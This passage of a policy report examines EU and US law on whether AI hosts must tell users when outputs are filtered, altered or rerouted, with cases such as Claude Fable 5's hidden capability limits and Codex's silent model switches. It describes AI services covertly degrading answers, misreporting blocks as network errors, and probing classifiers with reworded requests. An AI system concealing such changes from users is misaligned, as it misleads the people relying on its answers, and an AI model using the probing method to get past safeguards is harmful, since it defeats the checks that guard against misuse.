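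Article 53 requires companies that provide general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give businesses that build on a model information about its capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. The documentation describes the model, so it does not cover a filter that a separate host adds later, and Article 53 does not require any notice to users.

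The Act gives some hosts a reason to filter. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026. If such output is foreseeable and reproducible, a provider may not offer the system without reasonable safeguards. The regulation's preamble lists output controls and content filtering among the possible safeguards, but the new articles don't require the provider to tell a user when a filter has acted.

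### Logging duties and hosts that modify models

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those for screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A general chat app isn't high-risk unless its provider intends it for such a purpose. Even a hiring tool wouldn't necessarily have to log every sentence the host deletes, because Article 12 concerns events that help identify risks and monitor the system.

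These duties don't apply yet. The July amendments moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit and the other listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A host takes over the duties of a high-risk provider under Article 25 if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A substantial modification is a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. The name filter in Lyon is not such a change. But a host might become the provider of a hiring tool if it added a filter that strips employers' names from the tool's summaries of applicants, and this made the tool less accurate than the Act requires.

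The test for general-purpose models is different. Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat a company that modifies a model as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10²⁴. Filtering outputs involves no further training, so a host does not become the model's provider by blocking them, however many it blocks.

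Article 25 also requires a company that supplies a model, tool or service for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The maker of a hiring tool, for example, could use this duty to demand details of its cloud host's filters. The European Union has now made breaches of this duty subject to fines, but the duty itself also won't apply until the delayed high-risk rules do.

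Another amendment gives the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of AI systems that are part of a very large search engine, and of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The office can order these companies to explain their systems and retain data, so it could order OpenAI to keep records of its filtering. The invented host uses another company's model, so a national authority would supervise it instead.

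*DSA, AIA, and LLMs* concludes that the AI Act does not address content moderation. That is a fair reading, because the Act covers what a model is, whether a machine produced the text and how risky systems behave, but no article requires a host to tell users that it removed part of an answer.

### Correction and erasure of personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) mainly helps the person an answer is about, who is often not the person reading it. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and obliges companies to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people a right to correction, and Article 17 gives them a right to erasure on certain grounds, with exceptions that include freedom of expression. Girard can't require the host to erase an accurate report just because it embarrasses him.

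Whether an output block satisfies these articles depends largely on whether the model itself contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that language models don't store personal data, because their parameters hold relationships between fragments of words rather than records about people. On that view, Girard's rights concern the system's inputs and outputs, and a reliable filter might be enough. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, disagreed in its Opinion 28/2024, saying that a model trained on personal data may still contain them, depending on how likely it is that someone could extract them. If Girard's data are in the weights, filtering the outputs doesn't erase them.

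Even on Hamburg's view, blocking a wrong birth date is a poor way to correct it, because the person wants the right one. In April 2024, noyb filed a complaint in Austria about Max Schrems's birth date. According to noyb, OpenAI had said it could not block the wrong date without blocking everything else about him.

In its complaint to Norway's regulator about the false murder story, the group asked for a fine and an order to delete the false output and adjust the model. That case and the Austrian one have both moved to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European office. Both were still open in 2025, and there is no known ruling on either. Until there is one, a host can't be sure that blocking a name is a lawful answer to a request for correction or erasure.

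Article 18 fits a name block much better. A person who disputes the accuracy of their data can require the host to restrict its use while the host checks it. A temporary name block would be a sensible way to do this, and the host must inform the person before lifting the restriction. A block with no expiry date is harder to justify as a restriction during that check.

The GDPR also imposes two fairly clear disclosure duties. Article 12 gives the host one month, or three if the request is complex, to tell Girard what it has done about his request. If it blocked his name and left the model alone, the host should say so in its reply. Under Article 15, the subscriber can ask for a copy of their personal data, which would include their questions and any record that a filter had flagged their account. It is less clear whether the two deleted sentences count as the subscriber's personal data, since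 they are about Girard. The host may also have discarded them, and few people would think to ask for text they never saw.

The EU may change some of this. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the package that produced the AI amendments also proposed changes to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation.

### Misleading omissions and changes to the service

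Consumer law applies alongside the AI Act, which expressly leaves it intact. Article 7 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids traders from omitting information that the average consumer needs to make an informed transactional decision, such as whether to buy, keep or cancel a subscription. The ban applies if the omission is likely to change that decision.

The subscriber in Lyon would have a reasonable case if the host advertised complete answers and never mentioned that it removes passages. The case would be much weaker if the host clearly explained its filters before the sale. The subscriber would then have to argue that people need a notice with each answer to decide whether to keep paying, and a court might reject that argument when the host alters only three answers in a thousand.

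A false explanation is easier to challenge legally than silence, because Article 6 of the same directive covers false statements about a product's main characteristics. If a host reports a filtered answer as a network error and the subscriber then upgrades to a plan with "more reliable connections", the host has used a false statement to sell something. This kind of wording does occur, as when Qwen displayed a message about a connection problem in place of a finished answer.

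Directive 2019/770 on digital content and services covers changes made during a contract. It applies to paid services and to many free ones that collect personal data. Under Article 19, a trader that changes a service beyond what is needed to keep it in line with the contract must have a valid reason stated in the contract, charge nothing extra and inform the consumer clearly. If the change harms the consumer's use of the service more than slightly, the trader must give reasonable advance notice, and the consumer can cancel free of charge within 30 days.

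Deleting two sentences under an existing rule is not a change to the service in this sense, but adding a rule might be. If the host made its safety classifier slightly stricter and blocked 5,000 answers a day instead of 4,800, few subscribers would notice. But if it stopped answering questions about criminal trials, people who subscribed for legal research could argue that they should have had notice and a chance to leave.

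These rules protect consumers, so an app maker that buys access to a model has to rely on its contract with the host.

### The answer delivered in Lyon

France has written both consumer directives into its Consumer Code, while the DSA, the AI Act and the GDPR apply there directly. As of December 2026, these laws apply as follows to the answer that lost two sentences.

| Possible duty | Source | Status |
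|---|---|---|
| Tell the subscriber that this answer lost two sentences | No express rule | Absent |
| Give the subscriber a statement of reasons | DSA, Article 17 | Disputed, and unlikely because the model wrote the deleted text |
| Describe the filter in the terms | DSA, Article 14 | Disputed for a chatbot without web search |
| Offer a complaints system | DSA, Article 20 | Absent for a private chat |
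| Disclose that the user is dealing with AI, and mark the text | AI Act, Article 50 | Settled |
| Log the deletion | AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Absent, because the app is not high-risk |
| Tell Girard what the host did about his request | GDPR, Article 12 | Settled |
| Correct or erase the data instead of blocking the name | GDPR, Articles 16 and 17 | Disputed |
| Avoid misleading omissions | Directive 2005/29, Article 7 | Settled as a rule, disputed for a silent deletion |
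| Announce a new filter | Directive 2019/770, Article 19 | Settled if the filter changes the service and is not needed for conformity |

The subscriber can complain to Arcom, the French regulator for the DSA, or to the DGCCRF, the consumer authority. The consumer complaint looks more promising because it doesn't depend on who "provided" the deleted sentences. Girard would complain to the CNIL, the data protection authority. If the host has its main European office in another member state, Arcom and the CNIL would normally pass the complaints to their counterparts there.

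If the app searched the web for its answers, the host would struggle to deny that Article 14 applied, so its terms would need to describe the filter. If the subscriber had built a custom chatbot about the bribery case and the host had removed it, the host would probably owe the subscriber a statement of reasons. For an ordinary answer, though, the host can comply with the clearest of these duties without telling the subscriber that the model wrote more than the eight sentences delivered.

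## What United States law requires, and how far disclosure can be compelled

If the subscriber in Lyon lived in Ohio, no federal statute would expressly require the host to reveal that it had deleted two sentences about Paul Girard. The closest general rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Only the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, can enforce Section 5, so the subscriber could complain to the agency but couldn't sue the host under it.

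### When an unannounced edit is deceptive

The FTC's 1983 test for deception has three parts, according to ICLE, a law and economics research centre. A statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. The FTC judges this from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. The matter must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC need not show that the company actually deceived a particular customer, as Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, points out. Misleading even a small share of consumers can be enough, according to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026).

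False statements are the easiest to challenge. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, describe a 2020 ruling on a book about type 2 diabetes. The court declined to judge the book's medical theories but found two misleading claims in its advertising. One claim was that the programme had "nothing to do with changing your diet", although part of it dealt only with diet. If a host advertised "we never edit the model's answers", anyone with access to its event log could likewise check that claim. A "network error" message in place of a filtered answer is plainly false, though the FTC would still have to show that it mattered to customers.

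Omissions are harder to challenge than explicit claims. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, explains that the FTC can sometimes presume what consumers believe when a company leaves something out, but at other times needs evidence. He cites a 1976 case in which the FTC dismissed a complaint about unmarked souvenirs in Alaska because nobody had shown that buyers took them for local handicrafts.

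For the Ohio subscriber, the evidence might be a survey asking customers what they think happens to an answer before they see it. Most chatbot users have had a request declined, so they probably expect some filtering. Fewer would expect an answer that looks complete to be missing two sentences.

### The FTC's proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

On 1 July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement that would extend this test to how companies design AI systems. President Trump had ordered the statement in December 2025 to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. According to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, the order gave the FTC 90 days, so the proposal came almost four months late. Both sitting commissioners voted for it.

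The proposal treats AI companies as having told customers in their marketing, openly or by implication, that they try to give the best answer their technology and budgets allow. Users therefore expect answers that serve their own goals, and a company that secretly steers answers towards other goals is likely to be deceiving them, whatever its motive. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* lists the proposal's examples, which include training a model to correct supposed "historical injustices" in the facts, avoiding politically sensitive outputs under public pressure, and advancing the developer's own politics. Ordinary mistakes caused by the limits of the technology don't count as deception.

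The evidence for what users expect is thin. The proposal relies on a claim that more than 90 percent of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. Szóka and colleagues traced this figure to a Forbes article about an Anthropic report that 8.7 percent of users checked important facts in their conversations with Claude. The 8.7 percent presumably excludes people who checked elsewhere, in a book or a search engine. Even if the 90 percent figure were right, it would show only that people rely on the answers, which they might do while expecting the host to filter them.

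The FTC's proposal does not exempt changes to outputs that state law requires. It singles out Colorado's AI law, which the state rewrote in May 2026, because the law could make AI companies liable for discriminatory outcomes when customers use their products. The FTC believes a company might alter accurate outputs to avoid that liability, and that complying with the state law would not be a defence to a deception claim. It also argues that federal law overrides state laws that force companies to deceive consumers.

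A company can avoid liability by disclosing what it does, but Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) calls the standard for disclosure "fairly demanding". A line in the terms of service isn't enough, and neither is a single notice that the company later moves to the fine print. The further the practice departs from what users would expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be.

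In one respect this is stricter than Article 14 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which a host can satisfy through its terms and conditions. But the proposal covers disclosure of what a system is designed to do and doesn't call for a notice on each altered answer. A permanent line under the chat box saying "we remove some information about people for legal reasons" might satisfy the FTC, but it wouldn't tell the Ohio subscriber which answer had two sentences removed.

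The Federal Register published the text on 7 July as the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The statement was still listed there as a proposal at the end of August, and no final version is known. Finalising it would change little in law, since a policy statement is the least binding of the FTC's tools, according to BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive*. The agency would still have to bring a case and persuade a court.

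### Does the theory reach an ordinary output filter?

The proposal's general wording is broad enough to cover a filter that deletes a name to settle a complaint. It applies to companies that steer outputs towards "unexpected objectives" and away from those of the user, and such a filter serves the host and the complainant rather than the user. Spencer Fane's lawyers think the reasoning could extend to companies that rely on someone else's AI system, which would include hosts that did not train the model.

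The exemptions are narrower than they first appear. The proposal excludes limits imposed for cybersecurity. It also assumes that users don't expect content that is "clearly and unequivocally not protected by the First Amendment", the part of the Constitution that guarantees free speech. That covers some of what filters stop, but American law protects a great deal of speech that a cautious host would block. For the invented host's 6,000 daily interventions, the exemptions might work like this:

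| Reason for the intervention | Per day | Probably exempt | Probably not exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4,800 | Child sexual abuse material, help with cyberattacks | Lawful text caught by mistake, such as an accident report |
| Copyright | 900 | Whole songs or articles copied word for word | A review that quotes two lines, or an old hymn |
| Blocked names | 240 | At most the false statement complained of | True statements about the person, and all answers about namesakes |
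| Regional orders | 60 | Text that is also illegal in the United States | Criticism of a foreign government |

The name blocks are the worst fit for the exemption. Under the earlier assumptions, only about seven of the 240 would have repeated the false claim, and a false claim isn't always defamatory. The regional blocks affect Americans only if the host applies a foreign order outside the country that issued it.

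The FTC seems unlikely to use the theory against a name filter. All its examples of steering involve politics or discrimination, and its announcement refers to "undisclosed ideological objectives". The FTC also concedes in the proposal that AI systems pursue several objectives at once and that users often expect this. Sayyed objects to this selectivity, arguing that an undisclosed safety filter steers users away from their goals just as much as an undisclosed commitment to equity does. He wants the FTC to apply the same test to both and to require evidence of what users expected.

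Sayyed would also limit the theory to things that can be true or false, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named. An agency can't determine as a matter of fact whether advice about a marriage was the "best output". A silent deletion would easily pass his test, because whether the host removed the two sentences is a question of fact.

### Objections to the aims and objections to disclosure

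Most comments filed by the July deadline attack the FTC's goal, but the commenters are much more divided over disclosure itself.

EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) is almost entirely about state AI laws. EPIC argues that a company doesn't deceive anyone by obeying such a law, and that only Congress can override these laws. It defends them partly because many require companies to tell consumers when AI contributes to a decision or generates content.

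Even commenters who dislike state AI laws doubt that those laws conflict with Section 5. The Cato Institute shares the FTC's worry about the laws, but its *Public Comment* questions the agency's authority to act. ICLE knows of no state AI law that prevents a company from also obeying the FTC Act. Sayyed explains that a company can make the change a state requires and disclose it. A host that filters outputs to comply with a state law could do the same.

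The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, separates speech from conduct. It regards a developer's choices about what a chatbot may write as editorial decisions, which the First Amendment protects. Using AI to screen job applicants is conduct, so the government can forbid discrimination and require transparency, as New York City does for automated hiring tools. The ACLU objects that the disclosure standard is open-ended. If the FTC decides afterwards whether a notice was prominent enough to "shift consumer expectations", the agency can pressure companies whose editorial choices it dislikes.

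Szóka and colleagues, writing for TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, argue that the FTC can't police claims of accuracy or objectivity without deciding what is accurate and objective. In 2004 the agency's chairman declined to investigate Fox News over the slogan "Fair and Balanced" because he saw no way to do it without evaluating the news itself. They also object to the proposed remedy, which would require a company to tell users that its system isn't designed to give the best answer possible. In their view, companies make these editorial choices because they think the choices improve the answers, so the disclosure would force them to state an opinion they reject.

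The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation want the FTC to withdraw the statement, which they compare to an agency telling newspapers to report accurately or carry a warning (*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier*, 2026). But they support rules that make companies disclose facts. They suggest model cards, which are short technical descriptions of a model, and publishing system prompts, the hidden instructions that a company gives its model. They would wait before requiring benchmark scores, because many benchmarks don't reliably measure what they are meant to.

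None of these suggestions would reveal an output filter, which is separate from the model and its prompt. Still, the groups' argument for publishing system prompts also applies to filter rules. The text already exists, so the company doesn't have to write anything new or take a side in a political debate.

### What federal buyers ask about

The government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, because it can choose what it buys. A July 2025 executive order against "woke AI" in federal agencies sets principles for the language models those agencies buy. According to Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the order lets vendors meet one requirement by disclosing the system prompt to be open about ideological judgments.

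A purchasing regulation proposed in June 2026 would put similar principles into contracts. The clause that Szóka and colleagues quote would require the contractor to ensure that the model is truthful and is a "neutral, nonpartisan tool", and would bar the contractor from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into the model's outputs. The clause doesn't mention filters, block lists or changes made by other companies in the supply chain.

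A host that sold its service to a federal agency could therefore publish its system prompt and leave out the filter that makes all 6,000 daily changes. The clause makes the contractor responsible for how the model "is developed and monitored", which could be hard to meet for a reseller that neither trained the model nor runs it. Such a reseller would have to ask its suppliers what they filter before it could promise neutrality with any confidence. An agency can also use its own contract to require a list of active filter rules and notice when a supplier adds one.

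Szóka and colleagues point out a limit on combining the two policies. The FTC normally presumes that an advertising claim matters to customers, because the company chose to make it. That reasoning doesn't apply to a neutrality promise that the government required as a condition of a contract.

### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, often described as AI transparency laws, concern catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois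 will add independent audits in 2028.

These laws do not require user notices, for two reasons. First, as EPIC notes, SB 53's transparency rules apply only to developers of frontier models, which the law defines by the computing power used to train them. The hypothetical host runs a model that another company trained, so it has no duties under SB 53, however many answers it alters.

SB 53 is also limited by its subject matter, catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI is a frontier developer, but a filter that stops ChatGPT's response when a law professor's name appears falls far below that threshold. A framework might describe filters against biological weapons, since those reduce a catastrophic risk, but it would do so in general terms. A user whose biology question was blocked would learn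 nothing from it about that particular answer.

A state legislature could pass a separate law on filtering notices, but the law would have to survive a First Amendment challenge.

### How far the First Amendment allows compelled disclosure

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak as well as its power to stop it from speaking. Courts give the government more leeway to require some commercial disclosures. In the leading case, Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but left out that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission because the state required only "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of his own service. Such a requirement still cannot be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

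The Court limited compelled disclosure in NIFLA v. Becerra (2018). California had required clinics that opposed abortion to post a notice about the state's free and low-cost services, which included abortion. The notice was accurate, but it described services the clinics didn't provide, and its subject was controversial.

Moody v. NetChoice (2024) concerned Texas and Florida laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. The Supreme Court said that a platform's choices about what to display are expression, and that it is "no job for government" to correct the balance of private speech. ICLE and TechFreedom read this as protecting AI companies' choices about their outputs. That's a reasonable extension, though the Court didn't decide that question. Justice Barrett noted in a separate opinion that AI might raise different questions when no person makes the decision.

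The same two laws also required platforms to explain to users why they had removed a post, which makes them the closest American precedent for a notice about an altered answer. In 2022, a federal appeals court ruled against most of Florida's version, partly because the law demanded a "thorough rationale" for every decision, with penalties of up to $100,000 each. Another appeals court upheld the Texas version. The Supreme Court set both rulings aside and, citing Zauderer, told the lower courts to ask whether the required explanations unduly burden expression. That question remains open, and the answer will probably depend on how much explanation a law requires for each decision.

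An AI host is in a better position on that question than a social network was. Its software already identifies which rule was triggered, so it can send 6,000 automatic notices a day at almost no cost. But writing a reasoned explanation for each, at five minutes apiece, would take 500 hours of work a day.

After X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), a state should avoid requiring companies to give their opinions on controversial subjects. The case concerned a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. A federal appeals court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies convey their views on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". The same court ruled similarly that year in NetChoice v. Bonta, on a law that required businesses to assess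 whether their services might expose children to harmful content.

Later rulings support the same conclusion. In Volokh v. James (2025), another appeals court considered a New York law on how social networks handle reports of "hateful conduct". It said that requiring a special channel for reporting hateful conduct, as the state defines it, would compel speech and face stricter review than Zauderer's. In March 2026 the Supreme Court held in Chiles v. Salazar that a government's label for a law doesn't determine whether the law regulates speech. Calling a rule "consumer protection" therefore isn't enough to uphold it, although Sayyed notes that the Court still lists fraud among the traditional exceptions to First Amendment protection.

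### Which disclosures a law could safely require

Together these cases favour disclosures that state facts about the host's own service and leave out any judgment on the content. None of the cases involved an AI host, so the assessments below are predictions.

| What the law would make the host disclose | Risk of losing in court | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| That a filter removed text from this answer | Low | A fact about the host's own act |
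| Daily totals by type of intervention | Low | Factual, and cheap if the host keeps logs |
| That a court or agency ordered the change | Low | The host didn't make the choice, so the notice reveals no opinion of its own |
| The text of system prompts and filter rules | Medium | Factual, but the text may itself be protected expression or a trade secret |
| A written explanation for every altered answer | Medium to high | The burden grows with the number of answers |
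| How the host defines hate speech or misinformation | High | Resembles the reports in X Corp. v. Bonta |
| That the host puts ideology above accuracy | Very high | Makes the host condemn its own choices |

The wording of a required disclosure matters as much as its subject. "A filter removed two sentences under our policy on named individuals" states a fact, while a law requiring the host to write "we censored this answer" would dictate a judgment about the same event. In 2015 a federal appeals court struck down a rule that made manufacturers describe some of their products as not found to be "conflict free" if the minerals in them might have financed armed groups in the Congo. The court objected to making a company condemn itself in public, even though the rule was meant to inform buyers.

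A legislature would also have to choose the categories with care. A count of "safety" blocks is fairly neutral if the host may define the term. If the law required separate totals for misinformation and extremism, the host would have to decide which answers were extremist before counting them, and it could cite X Corp. v. Bonta in its defence. Categories based on who asked for the change, such as a court, a copyright owner or the host itself, avoid most of that problem.

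Courts may become stricter about all compelled disclosure. A June 2026 Lawfare article, quoted in the three advocacy groups' joint comment, reports that some courts appear to be rethinking how they review disclosure requirements. According to the article, laws that require facts will probably do better than laws that require interpretations, such as an assessment of bias.

A host that discloses voluntarily avoids these constitutional questions, but Section 5 then applies to what it says. If the hypothetical host promised to mark every altered answer but marked only 5,000 of the 6,000 it altered, the FTC could challenge the promise as an ordinary false claim. The FTC wouldn't need to rely on the theory in its July proposal or decide what the missing text should have said.

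## Telling users and developers that an answer was changed

Neither European nor American law expressly requires a notice with each altered answer, so hosts mostly decide what to tell people. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced safeguards that lowered the quality of some answers. Users received no notice of this at first, but both companies later added notices.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

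Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners, but comes with extra safeguards. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. Anthropic did not tell users when it applied another safeguard, against helping to build the most advanced language models. It disclosed that safeguard on page 13 of the system card, a 319-page document on the model's safety.

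The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's original description of the safeguard in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). The safeguard covered requests for help with tasks such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. Fable still answered these requests, but Anthropic limited how useful the answers were. The company listed three methods for doing this: modifying the prompt, steering the model's internal state, and fine-tuning a small part of its weights. It expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

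For the invented host, 0.03 percent of traffic would be 600 answers a day, a tenth as many as it already alters. If the host had 10,000 business customers, fewer than ten would receive most of those 600 answers, so each could get dozens of weakened answers a day. The 0.03 percent figure alone makes the effect on those customers look negligible.

Some critics objected to the restriction itself. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that medical researchers would get worse help with the AI side of their work.

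Others objected mainly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, found the visible filters frustrating but "intellectually consistent" and considered the hidden filter the damaging part. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from using Fable to develop frontier models, but calls the initial approach a serious mistake.

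Anthropic reversed the policy on the evening of 10 June. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as requests flagged for cybersecurity and biology already did. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the notices but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction.

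According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), revised on 11 June, the web, desktop and mobile apps show the user which model answered. In the API, Anthropic blocks the request and returns a reason, unless the app maker has set up a fallback. Some other interfaces always fall back and emit a "session event", so what the user sees there depends on how the interface handles that event.

### Why changes before generation need disclosure too

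Fable's hidden safeguard acted before or during generation, so a disclosure rule that covered only differences between raw and delivered output would have missed it. Yet, as with a silent deletion, the host picked out a request, made the answer less useful and left no sign of it. In one respect the user is worse off than with a deletion, because the better answer was never generated, so nobody can recover it from a log.

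Users should get a notice with an answer when the host acted because of something in their request or history. A rule covering everything that influences an answer would be impractical, since it would include even a hidden instruction about tone. When a host applies the same setting to everyone, it can publish the setting once and announce any changes. Goldman reports that Anthropic had faced complaints earlier in the year for quietly changing its programming tool, Claude Code, in ways that developers said made it worse. A dated note describing the changes would have been appropriate in that case.

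Fable's safeguard should have come with individual notices because a classifier selected the requests it applied to. A paragraph on page 13 of a technical document would also be a poor fit for the prominent disclosure the FTC proposed a few weeks later.

### The case for keeping a safeguard hidden

Anthropic argued that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, which lets the company release a model quickly with very few false positives.

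If a classifier catches 90 percent of the ways to word a forbidden request, someone who tries 20 wordings has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one past it, and can tell from the notices which one worked. Without notices, they receive 20 answers, about two of them unaltered, and have to work out which two. To resist probing, a classifier whose changes are disclosed must catch more wordings, and it will probably catch more harmless questions as well. On this view, notices mostly help people trying to break the rules and make the service worse for honest users.

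When Anthropic announced the change, it warned that users might see more false positives. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?", asked the day after Fable's release, triggered a switch to the weaker model. The biology filter presumably caused the switch, and that filter had been visible from the start. The example shows how broad a visible filter can be, but it doesn't show that adding a notice made one broader.

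The best evidence against this argument is that Anthropic gave notices for biology and cybersecurity from the first day, although someone who got around those filters could do at least as much harm as someone who got around this one. If visible safeguards were workable there, the main reason to hide this one was the release date. The predicted false positives may also have been temporary. By September 2026, Anthropic listed frontier model development among the categories in which it measured few false positives, but it didn't publish a rate.

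Secrecy also makes false positives harder to find. A user who is visibly blocked by mistake can complain, but a mistakenly weakened answer looks like an ordinary bad one. Anthropic would therefore have had few complaints to compare with its estimate.

The safeguard mainly targeted rival laboratories, which were also the users best able to detect it. They could run the code that Fable wrote, compare it with another model's and notice that it was worse, especially after Anthropic had announced that this might happen. A student with a small budget might miss the change and publish a misleading benchmark score. Eisner could separate blocked attempts from wrong answers in the *EnigmaForge* puzzles because the blocks were marked, but nobody can do that with answers that a host has weakened without marking them.

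A host can instead deter probing with penalties. To disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, including those about frontier model development. If a host charges for each of the 20 wordings above, an attacker still learns which one worked but pays for the failures. OpenAI temporarily limits access after repeated flags. Both methods penalise some innocent users, but those users know that something happened and can contest it.

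The argument that notices help people get around filters is much stronger against detailed notices than general ones. A host can tell someone that a biology filter blocked the answer without revealing which phrase triggered it or how close the score was to the threshold.

### How users discovered the Codex rerouting

On 12 February 2026, a subscriber to Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, noticed that it had become slower and felt different during the afternoon. The subscriber had been using GPT-5.3-Codex, but the log entry in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, lists GPT-5.2 as the model that answered. The entry also gives the status as "completed" and shows no error, so software that looked only for failures would have missed the switch.

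OpenAI had announced new security measures a week earlier. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned that automated monitoring might affect people doing cybersecurity work, but didn't mention that another model might answer their requests. OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation* explained that OpenAI could reroute requests to GPT-5.2 if the system detected signs of suspicious cyber activity. Users could report mistakes or verify their identity to regain access.

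The first notices appeared in a test version of the command-line tool, and OpenAI promised to add them to its other Codex products within days. Some users had already come up with their own explanations. One concluded in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that the company had been testing different models on its customers.

Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* reports that by April the notice had reached both the command-line tool and the app. One banner he quotes mentions "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk" and warns of slower responses, but those words don't tell the user that a weaker model is answering. Vaughan also describes false positives, including one involving a developer who was only tidying up a user interface.

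OpenAI's checks initially applied mostly to accounts, so an earlier conversation could affect an unrelated request. In that case, a notice reading only "this request was flagged" would be wrong, and rewording the request wouldn't help. OpenAI said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases, but it still describes account-level checks for the later GPT-5.6. These checks can slow down every request, including those unrelated to cybersecurity or biology.

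The newer process gives users more control. While a check runs, OpenAI tells users about the delay and may offer to retry with a faster, less capable model. Users decide whether to switch, and OpenAI promises not to switch models silently through this control. If the check fails, users see only "This content can't be shown", without a reason or any explanation of who made the decision.

Users need both a published policy and a mark on each affected answer. Anthropic had disclosed its policy, but Fable users couldn't tell which answers it affected. Codex users could find the replacement model recorded in each response, but they had no clear policy from OpenAI to explain it.

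### Status fields at five hosts

App makers need that mark in a form that software can read. The main hosts all provide some version of it:

| Host | Sign of a block | Distinct from a refusal? | Names the category? | Names the model that answered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Status "refusal" | Yes, despite the label | Usually | Yes |
| OpenAI | Status "content_filter", or an error such as "cyber_policy" | Yes | For some blocks | Yes |
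| Microsoft Azure | Status "content_filter", or an error if the prompt fails | Yes | Yes, often with severity | Yes |
| Google | A code such as "SAFETY" or "BLOCKLIST" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon Bedrock | Status "guardrail_intervened" or "content_filtered" | Yes | In an optional trace | Not in the standard response |

"Distinct" means that a reported block carries a code that an ordinary refusal lacks. An app can count blocks from these codes, but it usually has to read the answers to count refusals. OpenAI partly solves this with a separate field for refusals, which is mainly useful when an app has asked for output in a fixed structure. These codes and fields don't help if a host sends a stock apology as a normal answer, as one of the Chinese chat services did.

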